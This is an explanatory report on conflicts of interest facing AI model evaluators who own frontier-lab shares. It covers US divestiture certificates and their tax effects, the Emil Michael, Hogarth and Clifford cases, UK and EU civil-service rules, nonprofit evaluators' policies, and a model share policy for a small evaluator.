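Suppose Lena received her 30,000 shares when they were worth $83 each. They counted as $2.49 million of taxable pay, on which she owed about $921,000 in federal income tax at the top rate of 37%. A certificate cannot postpone that tax. If she later sold the shares at $100 each, she would have a capital gain of $510,000, and a certificate could defer about $121,000 in tax. If she sold at $70, she would have a loss, so there would be no tax on the sale to defer.

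In one example in the rules, a Commerce Department employee must sell stock he got by exercising options in an employee benefit plan. The gain counts as ordinary income, so he can't get a certificate of divestiture. The Office of Government Ethics' *Certificates of Divestiture and Capital Gains Requirement* (1999) reached the same conclusion for shares bought through an employee stock investment plan whose gains counted as earned income.

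The next table compares four people who each sell $3 million of shares at CAISI's request, assuming they have held the shares for more than a year and reinvest all the proceeds.

| How they got the shares | Taxed earlier as pay | Capital gain on sale | Federal tax a certificate can defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought for $0.1 million | $0 | $2.9 million | $690,000 |
| Exercised ordinary options for $0.1 million when the shares were worth $1.5 million | $1.4 million | $1.5 million | $357,000 |
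| Received under RSUs when worth $2.5 million | $2.5 million | $0.5 million | $119,000 |
| Received under RSUs when worth $3 million | $3 million | $0 | $0 |

A forced sale can be particularly costly for someone with incentive stock options, which get favourable tax treatment in the US. The whole profit can count as capital gain, but only if the holder keeps the shares for at least a year after exercising the options and two years after the company granted them. If a researcher exercised her options on leaving the lab and had to sell the shares within 90 days, much of the profit would be taxed as ordinary income, at a higher rate, and she couldn't defer the tax on that part.

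### Emil Michael's ethics agreement

The best-documented recent sale of lab shares by a US official was by Emil Michael, an investor who became under secretary of defense for research and engineering in May 2025 and leads the Pentagon's dealings with AI companies. He had helped to build the ride-hailing company Uber and had advised or sat on the boards of many start-ups. *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official leading the war* (Lazarus, 2026) reports that he calls himself "one of the best deal guys".

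In an agreement dated 20 March 2025 and published by the Office of Government Ethics (2025), Michael promised to dispose of 33 holdings within 90 days of his confirmation. Nineteen were venture funds and other private investments, and 14 were listed shares, including Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia. Until he sold each one, he would stay out of matters that affected it. He could instead give some to charitable trusts, provided that he, his spouse and his minor children had no financial interest in what remained when the trusts ended. He also agreed not to buy any of the holdings back without consulting ethics officials.

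He kept many other stakes under recusal, including stock in Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, and Cerebras, which makes AI chips. The department concluded that recusal over Cerebras would not substantially limit his ability to do the job.

Under the agreement, he would forfeit his unvested units or options at several companies unless the companies accelerated vesting before he took office. If they did, the two-year bar for extraordinary payments would apply. At Perplexity, he already held the unvested stock, and the company could buy it back after he resigned for what he had paid or less. If it chose not to, he could keep the stock.

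If a company let its right to buy back Michael's shares lapse, the effect on him would be much the same as if it had vested them early. But the agreement applies the two-year bar only to early vesting and similar changes. This gap mattered less at the Defense Department, where a separate law bars officials for two years from cases involving any organisation where they were an employee, officer or director. CAISI recruits face only the one-year rule, so their ethics officials should look closely at a lab that doesn't use a buyback right.

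### The xAI sale

The agreement named neither xAI nor KQ Partners, the entity through which Michael held his xAI shares, so it set no specific deadline for selling them. His general promise to obey § 208 still applied. IBTimes UK's *Who is Emil Michael?* gives the following sequence, based on his disclosures and Pentagon announcements.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Michael discloses an xAI stake worth $500,000 to $1 million |
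| May 2025 | He takes office |
| July 2025 | The Pentagon picks xAI's Grok as one of four commercial AI tools |
| 18 December 2025 | The Office of Government Ethics issues a certificate for the xAI stake |
| 22 December 2025 | The Pentagon announces an agreement to put xAI's technology on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform |
| 9 January 2026 | He sells the stake for $5 million to $25 million |

Fortune (2025) put the July contract at $200 million. Michael still owned the shares when the Pentagon made both deals, because a certificate only lets the holder defer tax on a sale. He sold them 22 days after receiving the certificate, almost eight months after taking office.

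His profit is uncertain. IBTimes UK reports a $24 million gain, but officials disclose values in broad ranges, and his are consistent with any rise from $4 million to $24.5 million. Some of the rise may have come before he took office, since the entry figure for a private stake is an estimate and may have been too low. How he got the stake and who bought it are not public. If his cost was close to the value he disclosed in March, the certificate could have postponed about $1 million to $5.8 million of federal tax, provided he reinvested the proceeds by 9 March.

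Richard Painter, the former White House ethics lawyer who criticised the Tech Force, told IBTimes UK that no decent ethics lawyer would let a defence official hold AI stock while involved in AI matters, and that there would be a very high chance of breaking the criminal law. The Pentagon did not answer detailed questions, but its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said Michael was "in full compliance with all ethics laws and regulations" and that any other claim was false.

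Both could be right, because Michael would have complied with § 208 if he had left every xAI decision to somebody else. The sources don't show whether he did. Choosing AI suppliers was so central to his job that a full recusal would have been hard, and the Pentagon could have answered much of the criticism by naming the official who handled xAI in his place. The certificate doesn't show whether he complied either, because the Office of Government Ethics had to find that selling was reasonably necessary but didn't have to decide whether he had followed the rules until then.

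The delay is also hard to explain from the public record. The Office of Government Ethics lists five certificates for Michael in its 2025 series, numbered 116 to 119 and 297. The last is presumably the December one, so he had already been through the process for other assets earlier that year. He may have struggled to find a buyer for the xAI shares or to get consent to sell them, but nobody has said so publicly.

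### The Perplexity stake

Michael held $2 million to $10 million of Perplexity stock when he took office, according to Gizmodo's *Pentagon’s Biggest Champion of Blacklisting Anthropic Has a Few Million Reasons*, which drew on The Lever's reading of his disclosure. He then led the Pentagon's public fight with Anthropic, which Gizmodo describes as a rival of Perplexity. Perplexity had no direct contract with the Defense Department, but it had agreed to supply its search engine to federal agencies.

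His recusal covered matters with a direct and predictable effect on Perplexity. It is open to question whether a ban on Anthropic had such an effect, and Lena would face the same question if she tested lab B while owning shares in lab A. The link seems weaker in his case because Perplexity mainly sells search and has used Anthropic's models, so a ban could hurt it as well as help it. That suggests he did not breach § 208, but it would not reassure someone who thought that an official punishing one AI company should own no stake in another.

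His influence over the industry also grew. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* describes him as a member of President Trump's "super intelligence" task force and reports that he threatened to use export controls against uncooperative AI companies. A recusal that was workable for a research official is harder to keep once he helps set policy for every AI company. Michael later sold Perplexity shares too, although his agreement had let him keep them.

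### What carries over to lab researchers

Michael, who was choosing what the Pentagon would buy, had far more power than a CAISI evaluator, who tests models and reports on them. His portfolio was also much more complicated, and his tax position was probably different. The Office of Government Ethics can issue certificates only for capital gains, so at least part of his xAI profit must have been a capital gain. A researcher paid in RSUs would often have little gain to defer.

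A researcher with private shares would still face the timing problem. She too would need a buyer, might have to wait for a certificate, and would own a stake in the lab until the sale went through. Outsiders would find it even harder to check her recusal, since she would normally have no public ethics agreement.

An ethics official at CAISI could avoid one weakness of Michael's agreement by listing every lab holding by name, including those owned through another entity, with a date for selling each. If the lab then refused to consent to a sale, the official would have to approve a new date in writing, leaving a record of why the sale was late.

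### When to sell

Suppose Omar's 60,000 private shares are worth $3 million on his first day at CAISI and are rising at a rate that would double their value in a year. If he sold them after eight months, about as long as Michael took, he would get about $4.8 million. Some of the public would suspect that his work at CAISI had contributed to the gain of about $1.8 million, even if it was unrelated.

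An appointee who sells his lab shares on his first day avoids suspicion over them but gives up their future growth. He might also lose the job within a week, as Collin Burns did, and the lab would have no obligation to sell him the shares again. If the shares gained $3 million over the next year, he would miss that gain, while the proceeds of his sale would earn $210,000 in a diversified fund that returned 7%.

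Shares can also fall, and a researcher who sells early avoids that risk. Michael sold less than a month before SpaceX and xAI announced their $1.25 trillion merger, the subject of Gibson Dunn's *Robert Little Interviewed by The Texas Lawbook on Representing SpaceX* (2026). If he had waited, he would probably have ended up with SpaceX stock. Its price swung widely after the June listing, and nobody could have known in January what he would get for it.

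Tax should matter less to most researchers' choice than to early employees'. Someone whose shares came from recent RSUs has little gain to defer, so she can sell before she starts and arrive with no stake. If Priya sold before starting, she would lose the chance to postpone $690,000. She should start the job, apply for the certificate on her first day and stay out of affected work until she has sold.

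CAISI could lower the risk of selling early by giving recruits work that doesn't affect any lab for their first two or three months and requiring them to sell only after that. A recruit whose job fell through in the first week would still have her shares. But the agency would be paying a scarce expert to do other work during that time, and the delay would help only if it had a fixed end.

Omar could also promise to give any gain after his first day to charity. That would answer the complaint that he was getting rich in office. But he would lose money if the price fell, so he would still have a reason to avoid publishing a damaging result.

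## Rules at UK and EU bodies, private evaluators and nonprofits

If Omar took a job in London or Brussels, or at a nonprofit, § 208 would not apply to him, and he couldn't use the US exemptions for small holdings or get a certificate of divestiture. The British civil service's and the EU's rules set no thresholds and leave more to officials' judgement. Private evaluators largely write their own rules.

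### Britain's civil service rules

Staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI) are civil servants, who may generally invest as they like. But the Civil Service Management Code (UK Civil Service, 2016) bars them from taking part in any decision "which could affect the value of their private investments". They must declare any shares, including a partner's or child's, whose value they could raise through their official position, and their department can order them to sell.

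This wording is broader than § 208 because it covers decisions that could affect Lena's shares in lab A. Under § 208, she could argue that a test of lab B's model has no direct and predictable effect on them. The Code is narrower in another respect, because it is about taking decisions, and a tester who hands her results to a manager might claim that the manager makes the decisions. AISI could close that gap by treating the choice of tasks and the wording of findings as decisions.

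The UK government's *Declaration and management of outside interests in the Civil Service*, updated in November 2024, requires departments to remove the conflict when an official declares an existing interest that puts their judgement at risk. The department can change the official's duties, recuse them, have them sell the interest, or end one of their roles. If the conflict is only a future possibility or a matter of appearances, the official can carry on with safeguards such as closer monitoring. The line manager usually decides, ideally with a colleague checking the decision.

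The guidance also covers more people than § 208 does. Officials should consider the interests of parents, siblings, adult children and close friends, as far as they can reasonably be expected to know about those interests. If Lena's brother owned shares in lab B, she would have to declare them at AISI, but § 208 would not cover them.

Candidates declare their interests before the department makes an offer. That timing suits lab researchers because Omar could find out, before resigning and forfeiting $5 million, that AISI wanted him to sell his equity. The weakness is that his future line manager may be desperate to hire him.

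AISI doesn't appear to have published its own rule on shareholdings. Its *Careers* page covers nationality and security vetting. Its *Expression of Interest*, a late 2026 advert for cybersecurity and autonomy specialists at £65,000 to £145,000 a year, refers applicants to the Civil Service Code but doesn't mention shares. A sentence telling lab staff to expect questions about their equity would save time for applicants and AISI.

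A forced sale can cost more in Britain because the tax system has no equivalent of the certificate of divestiture. If Priya's $2.9 million gain were taxed in Britain at the 24% rate, she would owe about $696,000 and could not postpone the tax by moving the money into a diversified fund.

The rules on leaving also reduce the value of going back to a lab. Under the 2016 edition, civil servants need approval for one year after leaving, or two for senior staff, to join an employer they have had official dealings with or whose competitors' commercial secrets they have seen. The department can also impose a waiting period. Omar hoped to earn $1 million by going back to his old lab for the last six months of his vesting schedule, but he would get none of it if he had to wait six months.

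### Ian Hogarth's fixed sale price

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of AISI's predecessor, the Foundation Model Taskforce, in June 2023 and later chaired the institute. When the UK government announced his taskforce appointment, it said he would sell his personal holdings in companies building foundation models or safety tools for them (*Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*).

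*Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), lists four investments that fell directly within the taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Stability AI, and the smaller AI firms Conjecture and Lakera. Hogarth sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, and also in Faculty, an AI company outside the scope. He arranged to receive no personal gain from Stability AI. He remained a partner at the venture firm Plural but stepped back from its decisions about companies within the institute's scope.

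Under the most unusual term, Hogarth sold his shares at their June 2023 values, even if they had risen since, so that he could not profit from anything that happened after his appointment.

Under the same terms, Omar would get $3 million for his 60,000 shares even if they were worth $4.8 million when he sold them eight months into the job. This would help protect him from accusations of getting rich in office, but the buyer would gain the other $1.8 million. If the buyer were his old lab, a rule meant to keep him independent would give a large discount to a company he might test. Sending the $1.8 million to a charity or the Treasury would avoid this.

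A fixed price also weakens the conflict of interest before the sale, provided the shares have risen. If the market price is $80 and Omar will get $50 regardless, he loses nothing if a damaging report cuts the market price to $72. The effect is much weaker on his first day, when the market price is also $50 and a fall could make a buyer refuse to pay that much.

The rule is easier to justify for a chair than for a tester. Hogarth was an established investor with other assets. For a researcher whose savings are mostly in one lab, giving up $1.8 million would mean losing the equivalent of about nine years' pay at the top of AISI's scale.

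### Matt Clifford's frozen investments

Matt Clifford, another investor, joined AISI's advisory board in November 2023 and became the prime minister's AI Opportunities Adviser in January 2025. *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*, from DSIT, lists 40 direct investments, none in a frontier lab.

DSIT froze most of this portfolio. While he was an adviser, Clifford could not make new AI investments or change the size of his existing ones without written permission from the department's top civil servant. If he got permission to sell, that official could deny him any gain made since the day before he started. He also had to stay out of public procurement decisions. For ten weeks after the job ended, he could not take part in investment decisions or give investment advice at Entrepreneur First, the venture firm he ran.

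He did have to sell his stake in Faculty, within six months if possible and for no more than it was worth when he signed the agreement. He has since sold all of it.

A freeze prevents an adviser from trading on what he learns, but he still gains if his policies make his shares more valuable. That may be tolerable for someone with dozens of small private stakes who advises on broad policy. A freeze would do little to reduce the conflict of interest for Omar, who has $3 million in one company and might test its models.

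Clifford led the government's review of AI opportunities from July to September 2024, but DSIT published his declaration of interests only on 10 October, the day it answered a freedom of information request about it. The declaration showed which companies he had invested in but not how much his shareholdings were worth. According to DSIT's *Response* (2024), their value was personal data and exempt from release.

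The government has published even less in some later cases. Sovereign AI's *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026) announced that the new managing partner of the state-backed AI investment body would stay out of decisions that raised a conflict. It did not disclose her holdings or the terms she had agreed to.

### Clifford's move to Anthropic

Clifford's next job was a test of whether outsiders would accept an officially approved recusal. On 1 September 2026 he started at Anthropic, leading its dealings with governments outside North America. He planned to keep chairing the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk science. ARIA doesn't oversee labs, but it funds AI research and is an Anthropic customer, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*.

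Officials had known about the plan since 31 July. In a letter to Parliament, the science minister, McDonald (2026), said that officials assessed the conflict and agreed terms in August. Clifford would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and safeguards would prevent Anthropic from gaining an advantage from information he obtained as ARIA's chair. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, was not persuaded and called the overlap "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter published by the House of Commons. Clifford decided to resign on 6 September.

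He agreed to stay until 6 November under tighter terms. ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic during that time, and had to report to the department every two weeks on how it was using the safeguards. McDonald also asked officials to look at ways to strengthen the department's process for handling conflicts.

The Next Web points out that nobody has alleged that Clifford acted improperly. The terms in McDonald's letter deal with Clifford's job and with information. They don't mention Anthropic equity, though the company commonly pays its staff partly in shares. The department had a month to prepare and could have published the terms, including any shares he was due to receive, on the day Anthropic announced the appointment. MPs might still have objected, but they would have known what the terms were.

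### The EU AI Office and its scientific panel

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, so the EU's Staff Regulations bind its officials, and its temporary and contract staff have equivalent duties. Under Article 11a, officials must not deal with a matter in which they have a personal interest, such as a financial one, that could impair their independence. The article also bars them from keeping or acquiring an interest in a company under their institution's authority if the interest is of a "kind or magnitude" that might impair their independence.

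The ban on keeping such an interest goes further than § 208, which would let Lena keep her lab A shares if she stayed out of affected matters. At the AI Office, which supervises lab A under the AI Act, she might have to sell even if she never worked on matters involving the lab. But the Staff Regulations set no monetary threshold, so someone with €10,000 of Alphabet stock would need a ruling from the Commission. Candidates have to declare possible conflicts before the Commission hires them.

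Article 11 is the nearest EU equivalent to the US ban on outside pay. Officials need permission to accept payments from outside their institution, except for services they performed before their appointment. Shares that vested before Lena joined should fit that exception. It is less clear whether the exception covers units that vested while she was on leave from the lab, because the lab grants them partly as a reward for staying. The disagreement between Scott Kupor and his critics over what an RSU pays for would come up in Brussels too, so Lena would be wise to get written permission first.

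The AI Act also provides for a scientific panel of outside experts, who advise the AI Office and can alert it to serious risks from general-purpose models. The Commission set up the panel, which can have up to 60 members, through Implementing Regulation 2025/454. The Act requires members to be independent of "any provider" of AI systems or general-purpose models and to make a public declaration of interests.

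Members must be independent of every provider, so an expert with a large stake in one lab can't qualify just by recusing themselves from that lab's cases. The Act doesn't define how many shares are too many, but outsiders can form a view from members' public declarations. They can't see the declarations of ordinary AI Office staff.

The same independence criteria apply when the Commission appoints outside experts to evaluate a model. A private evaluator that wants this work has a reason to limit its staff's lab shares, even if its own policy doesn't require it.

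### METR, Apollo Research and AVERI

In the summary of its published conflict of interest policy, METR commits to reduce conflicts where possible and disclose any remaining ones in its reports on companies. The summary sets no limit on staff shareholdings, so a recruit needs to check the full policy before assuming that keeping or selling shares will be acceptable.

METR has taken no funding from AI companies and can't accept donations made by frontier lab employees or at their direction. It does use large amounts of free model access from the labs.

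This is stricter than METR's earlier rule. As Barnes wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR used to be open to donations from individual lab employees, other than senior decision-makers, as long as these donations made up less than half of its funding. The stricter rule may be expensive now that Anthropic's listing has made many lab employees rich. As METR words it, the rule applies to current employees but not former ones, who may own just as many shares.

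METR competes with labs for researchers, and Barnes wrote in the same post that fundraising limited its hiring to some degree. METR's *Careers* page describes its base salaries as competitive with those at top labs. Such a salary would close the salary gap for someone like Omar, but he would still forfeit his unvested equity.

Barnes, METR's founder, retained equity in OpenAI. She wrote that she would have sold it sooner, but opportunities to sell came only occasionally. OpenAI did not let her donate it, put it in a donor-advised fund (an account that holds money for later gifts to charity) or give it to another employee. In September 2021 she made a legally binding pledge to donate 80% of it.

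A pledge like this reduces the conflict but doesn't eliminate it. If the equity were worth $1 million, a 10% fall would cost its owner $20,000 instead of $100,000. The chosen charities would lose the other $80,000, and someone who gives away most of their equity presumably cares about those charities.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) differs from METR in its approach to donations. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched AVERI in January 2026 to promote outside audits of labs rather than conduct them. At launch, AVERI said its donors included current and former lab employees below executive level. Brundage also led the paper *Frontier AI Auditing*, which recommends that lead auditors own no direct equity in the company they audit. An institute that shapes auditing standards can affect every lab's costs, so AVERI has reason to consider its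 donors' shares too.

General company and charity law in the United States and Britain doesn't require evaluators such as Apollo Research or AVERI to ban staff from owning lab shares. Candidates should ask for the written rules on shares, recusal and lab money before they resign from a lab. US charities must state in their annual tax return whether they have a conflict policy, but knowing that one exists isn't very informative. A standard charity policy mainly covers directors who might profit from the charity's own contracts, and could easily miss a junior researcher who owns $2 million of shares in the lab she is testing.

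### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of outside trustees with power over who sits on the company's board. In *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, Lazzaro (2024) described the trustees as financially disinterested and able to dismiss directors who fail to uphold the company's mission, but added that it wasn't clear exactly how a dismissal would work.

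Trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic don't have Omar's problem, but they can still hope for a job there. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, became a trustee in January 2026. Anthropic later announced that he had stepped down to become its first Chief Global Affairs Officer and that the Trust would choose his successor through its normal process. A news report reposted by Penfrat (2026) dates his arrival to August and names him as Clifford's boss.

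Executives at labs usually receive equity, so a trustee who expects a job offer has a financial reason to please the managers he helps oversee. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the date the job talks began, and there is no sign that they influenced anything Cuéllar did as a trustee. Section 208 would treat a federal official's job talks as a financial interest from the start.

The Trust could adopt a similar rule, requiring trustees to report any approach from the company immediately and to stop voting during any talks. It could also make them wait a year before taking a job at Anthropic. A waiting period might put off candidates who want to keep that option open, but the rule would matter most for them.

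### The ban on auditors' shares

US securities regulators long ago settled a similar question for financial auditors. An accounting firm is not independent if the firm itself, a member of the audit team, or a team member's spouse or dependant directly owns even one share in the client. The ban also covers people who supervise the audit and partners in the lead partner's office, but a junior accountant in another city can usually own the client's stock. When the firm takes on a new client, the people covered by the ban can sell their shares before the work begins.

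If these rules applied to AI evaluators, Omar could not test his old lab's models while he owned any of its shares. Even after selling, he would have to stay out of any audit covering a period when he worked there. But he could test a rival's models while still holding those shares, because the ban covers shares in the client, not in its competitors. This limit makes more sense in accounting than in AI, because an auditor's findings about one company seldom move a competitor's shares much, while a serious finding about one AI lab could help its few rivals.

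If a member of an audit team takes a senior financial reporting job at a client, the audit firm generally can't audit that client until a year has passed. Even that rule wouldn't cover a government affairs job like Cuéllar's.

A strict ban on holdings still requires checks that people comply with it. In 2000 the US securities regulator published an outside review that found more than 8,000 violations of the independence rules at PricewaterhouseCoopers, many of them investments by partners. The firm had relied heavily on its professionals to report their own holdings, and random checks found that many partners had failed to report violations.

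### Independence rules in AI laws

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risks. It doesn't restrict what those evaluators own. A lab could therefore comply by naming an evaluator whose entire team held shares in the lab.

SB 813, a California bill from the same year, would have had the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers. The state would have considered each applicant's independence from the AI industry. A test this general can take shareholdings into account, but a researcher can't tell from it whether to sell their shares.

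The closest match to the auditing rule comes from an older, narrower New York City law that requires employers to have certain hiring software audited for bias. Since 2023, the city's rules have disqualified any auditor with a direct financial interest, or a material indirect one, in the employer or the software vendor at any time during the audit. Legislators could adapt that wording for frontier models in a few lines and extend it to cover an evaluator's shares in rival labs.

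The definition of "independent" is the first thing to check in a new auditing bill, including the California one that OpenAI has backed. If it only bars labs from owning or controlling the evaluator, individual testers can still hold millions of dollars of lab stock.

### A model policy for a 30-person evaluator

Suppose a new nonprofit evaluator has 20 people who design, run or review tests, three leaders and seven operations staff. Six of the testers own lab shares, four in listed labs and two in a private one. Because § 208 doesn't apply, the evaluator can choose its own rules. The following policy treats shares in rival labs more strictly than the auditing ban does, but allows more time to sell.

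| | Testers, leaders and board members | Operations staff |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Before accepting an offer, then yearly and within a week of any change | The same |
| Listed lab shares | Sell within 30 days of starting, or of a lock-up ending | May keep them but not buy more |
| Private lab shares | Sell at the first permitted opportunity, within 12 months | May keep them but not buy more |
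| While they own lab shares | No part in testing any lab or approving its results | No access to unpublished results |
| After leaving a lab | No part in testing that lab for a year | No restriction |

Declarations should include options, RSUs, contracts to sell shares later, funds that specialise in AI, talks about future jobs and any promise of rehiring. They should cover listed parent companies such as Alphabet and SpaceX. One compliance officer would see the amounts, and managers would learn only which tests a person can't join. The evaluator should ask for the declaration before the recruit accepts, so that nobody resigns from a lab without knowing the terms. Having to declare would probably deter few recruits, though some may not want to reveal a partner's finances. If a partner owns lab shares, the employee would stay out of that lab's tests, but the partner would not have to sell,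 because the evaluator has no authority over someone it doesn't employ.

The four testers with listed shares can sell them on an exchange, so there is little reason to let them keep even $15,000 worth. The rule will deter people who expect the shares to rise sharply, and early employees with large untaxed gains. Priya would owe about $690,000 in US federal tax straight away, because staff at private evaluators can't get a certificate of divestiture, so she might reasonably prefer to join CAISI.

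Staff would agree to a selling schedule before they saw any confidential results, so that they couldn't use those results to time their sales. They would keep whatever price they got. Fixing the price on their first day, as DSIT did for Hogarth, could cost someone like Omar $1.8 million and drive away people the evaluator needs.

The two testers with private shares get 12 months to sell because they may have to wait for a tender offer. If none comes in that time, the evaluator would move them permanently to work that doesn't involve testing labs. That uncertainty may put off researchers from OpenAI, who can't know when they will next be able to sell.

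Keeping shareholders out of every lab's tests is practical for a team of this size. A 40-person-week test would take all 20 testers two weeks, and 2.9 weeks without the six shareholders. If the four with listed shares sold them, 18 people could do the test in 2.2 weeks. For the ten-person CAISI team in the earlier example, the same broad rule lengthened each test from four weeks to ten.

Staff who hold shares in a lab could still brief the testers on how its systems work. The evaluator would keep a record of each briefing, and colleagues without shares would choose the tests and write the findings. But someone who left a lab to test models might spend months building software instead, and some candidates will choose an employer that lets them start testing at once.

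The evaluator would not hire testers who are on leave from a lab, because selling their shares doesn't remove the conflict of interest while the lab still employs them and more units are vesting. This rule may lose the evaluator more recruits than any other, since it excludes anyone who would come for two years but is unwilling to forfeit several million dollars. The evaluator could still hire such people for engineering work that doesn't affect a lab's results.

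The evaluator would also refuse money from labs, their current employees, and former employees who still own lab shares. Otherwise its budget could depend on the share prices of the companies it tests. If a researcher costs $300,000 a year, turning down a $3 million gift means giving up ten years of one researcher's work. The evaluator would accept free model access and disclose it, because it can't test unreleased models without the labs' help.

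The evaluator would publish the policy and, every year, the lab interests of its leaders and board members. In each test report, it would state how many people were recused and confirm that nobody who chose the tests or approved the findings owned shares in any lab. If the evaluator made an exception, the report would include the person's name, the lab and the approximate value of the shares. Testers who follow the rules would keep their finances private, because publishing everyone's holdings would deter more recruits and readers would learn little about the result.

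An outside accountant would check the brokerage statements of five randomly chosen staff each year. Someone hiding shares would have a one-in-six chance of being picked in any year, and about a 42% chance over three years. Some recruits will find this intrusive, but the PricewaterhouseCoopers review shows how much a firm can miss when it relies on self-reporting.

If the policy turns away too many good candidates, the evaluator should relax the 12-month limit on private shares first. People who own these shares are already excluded from the tests, so if they had another year, the evaluator would lose some of their time but wouldn't be putting a shareholder in charge of a result.
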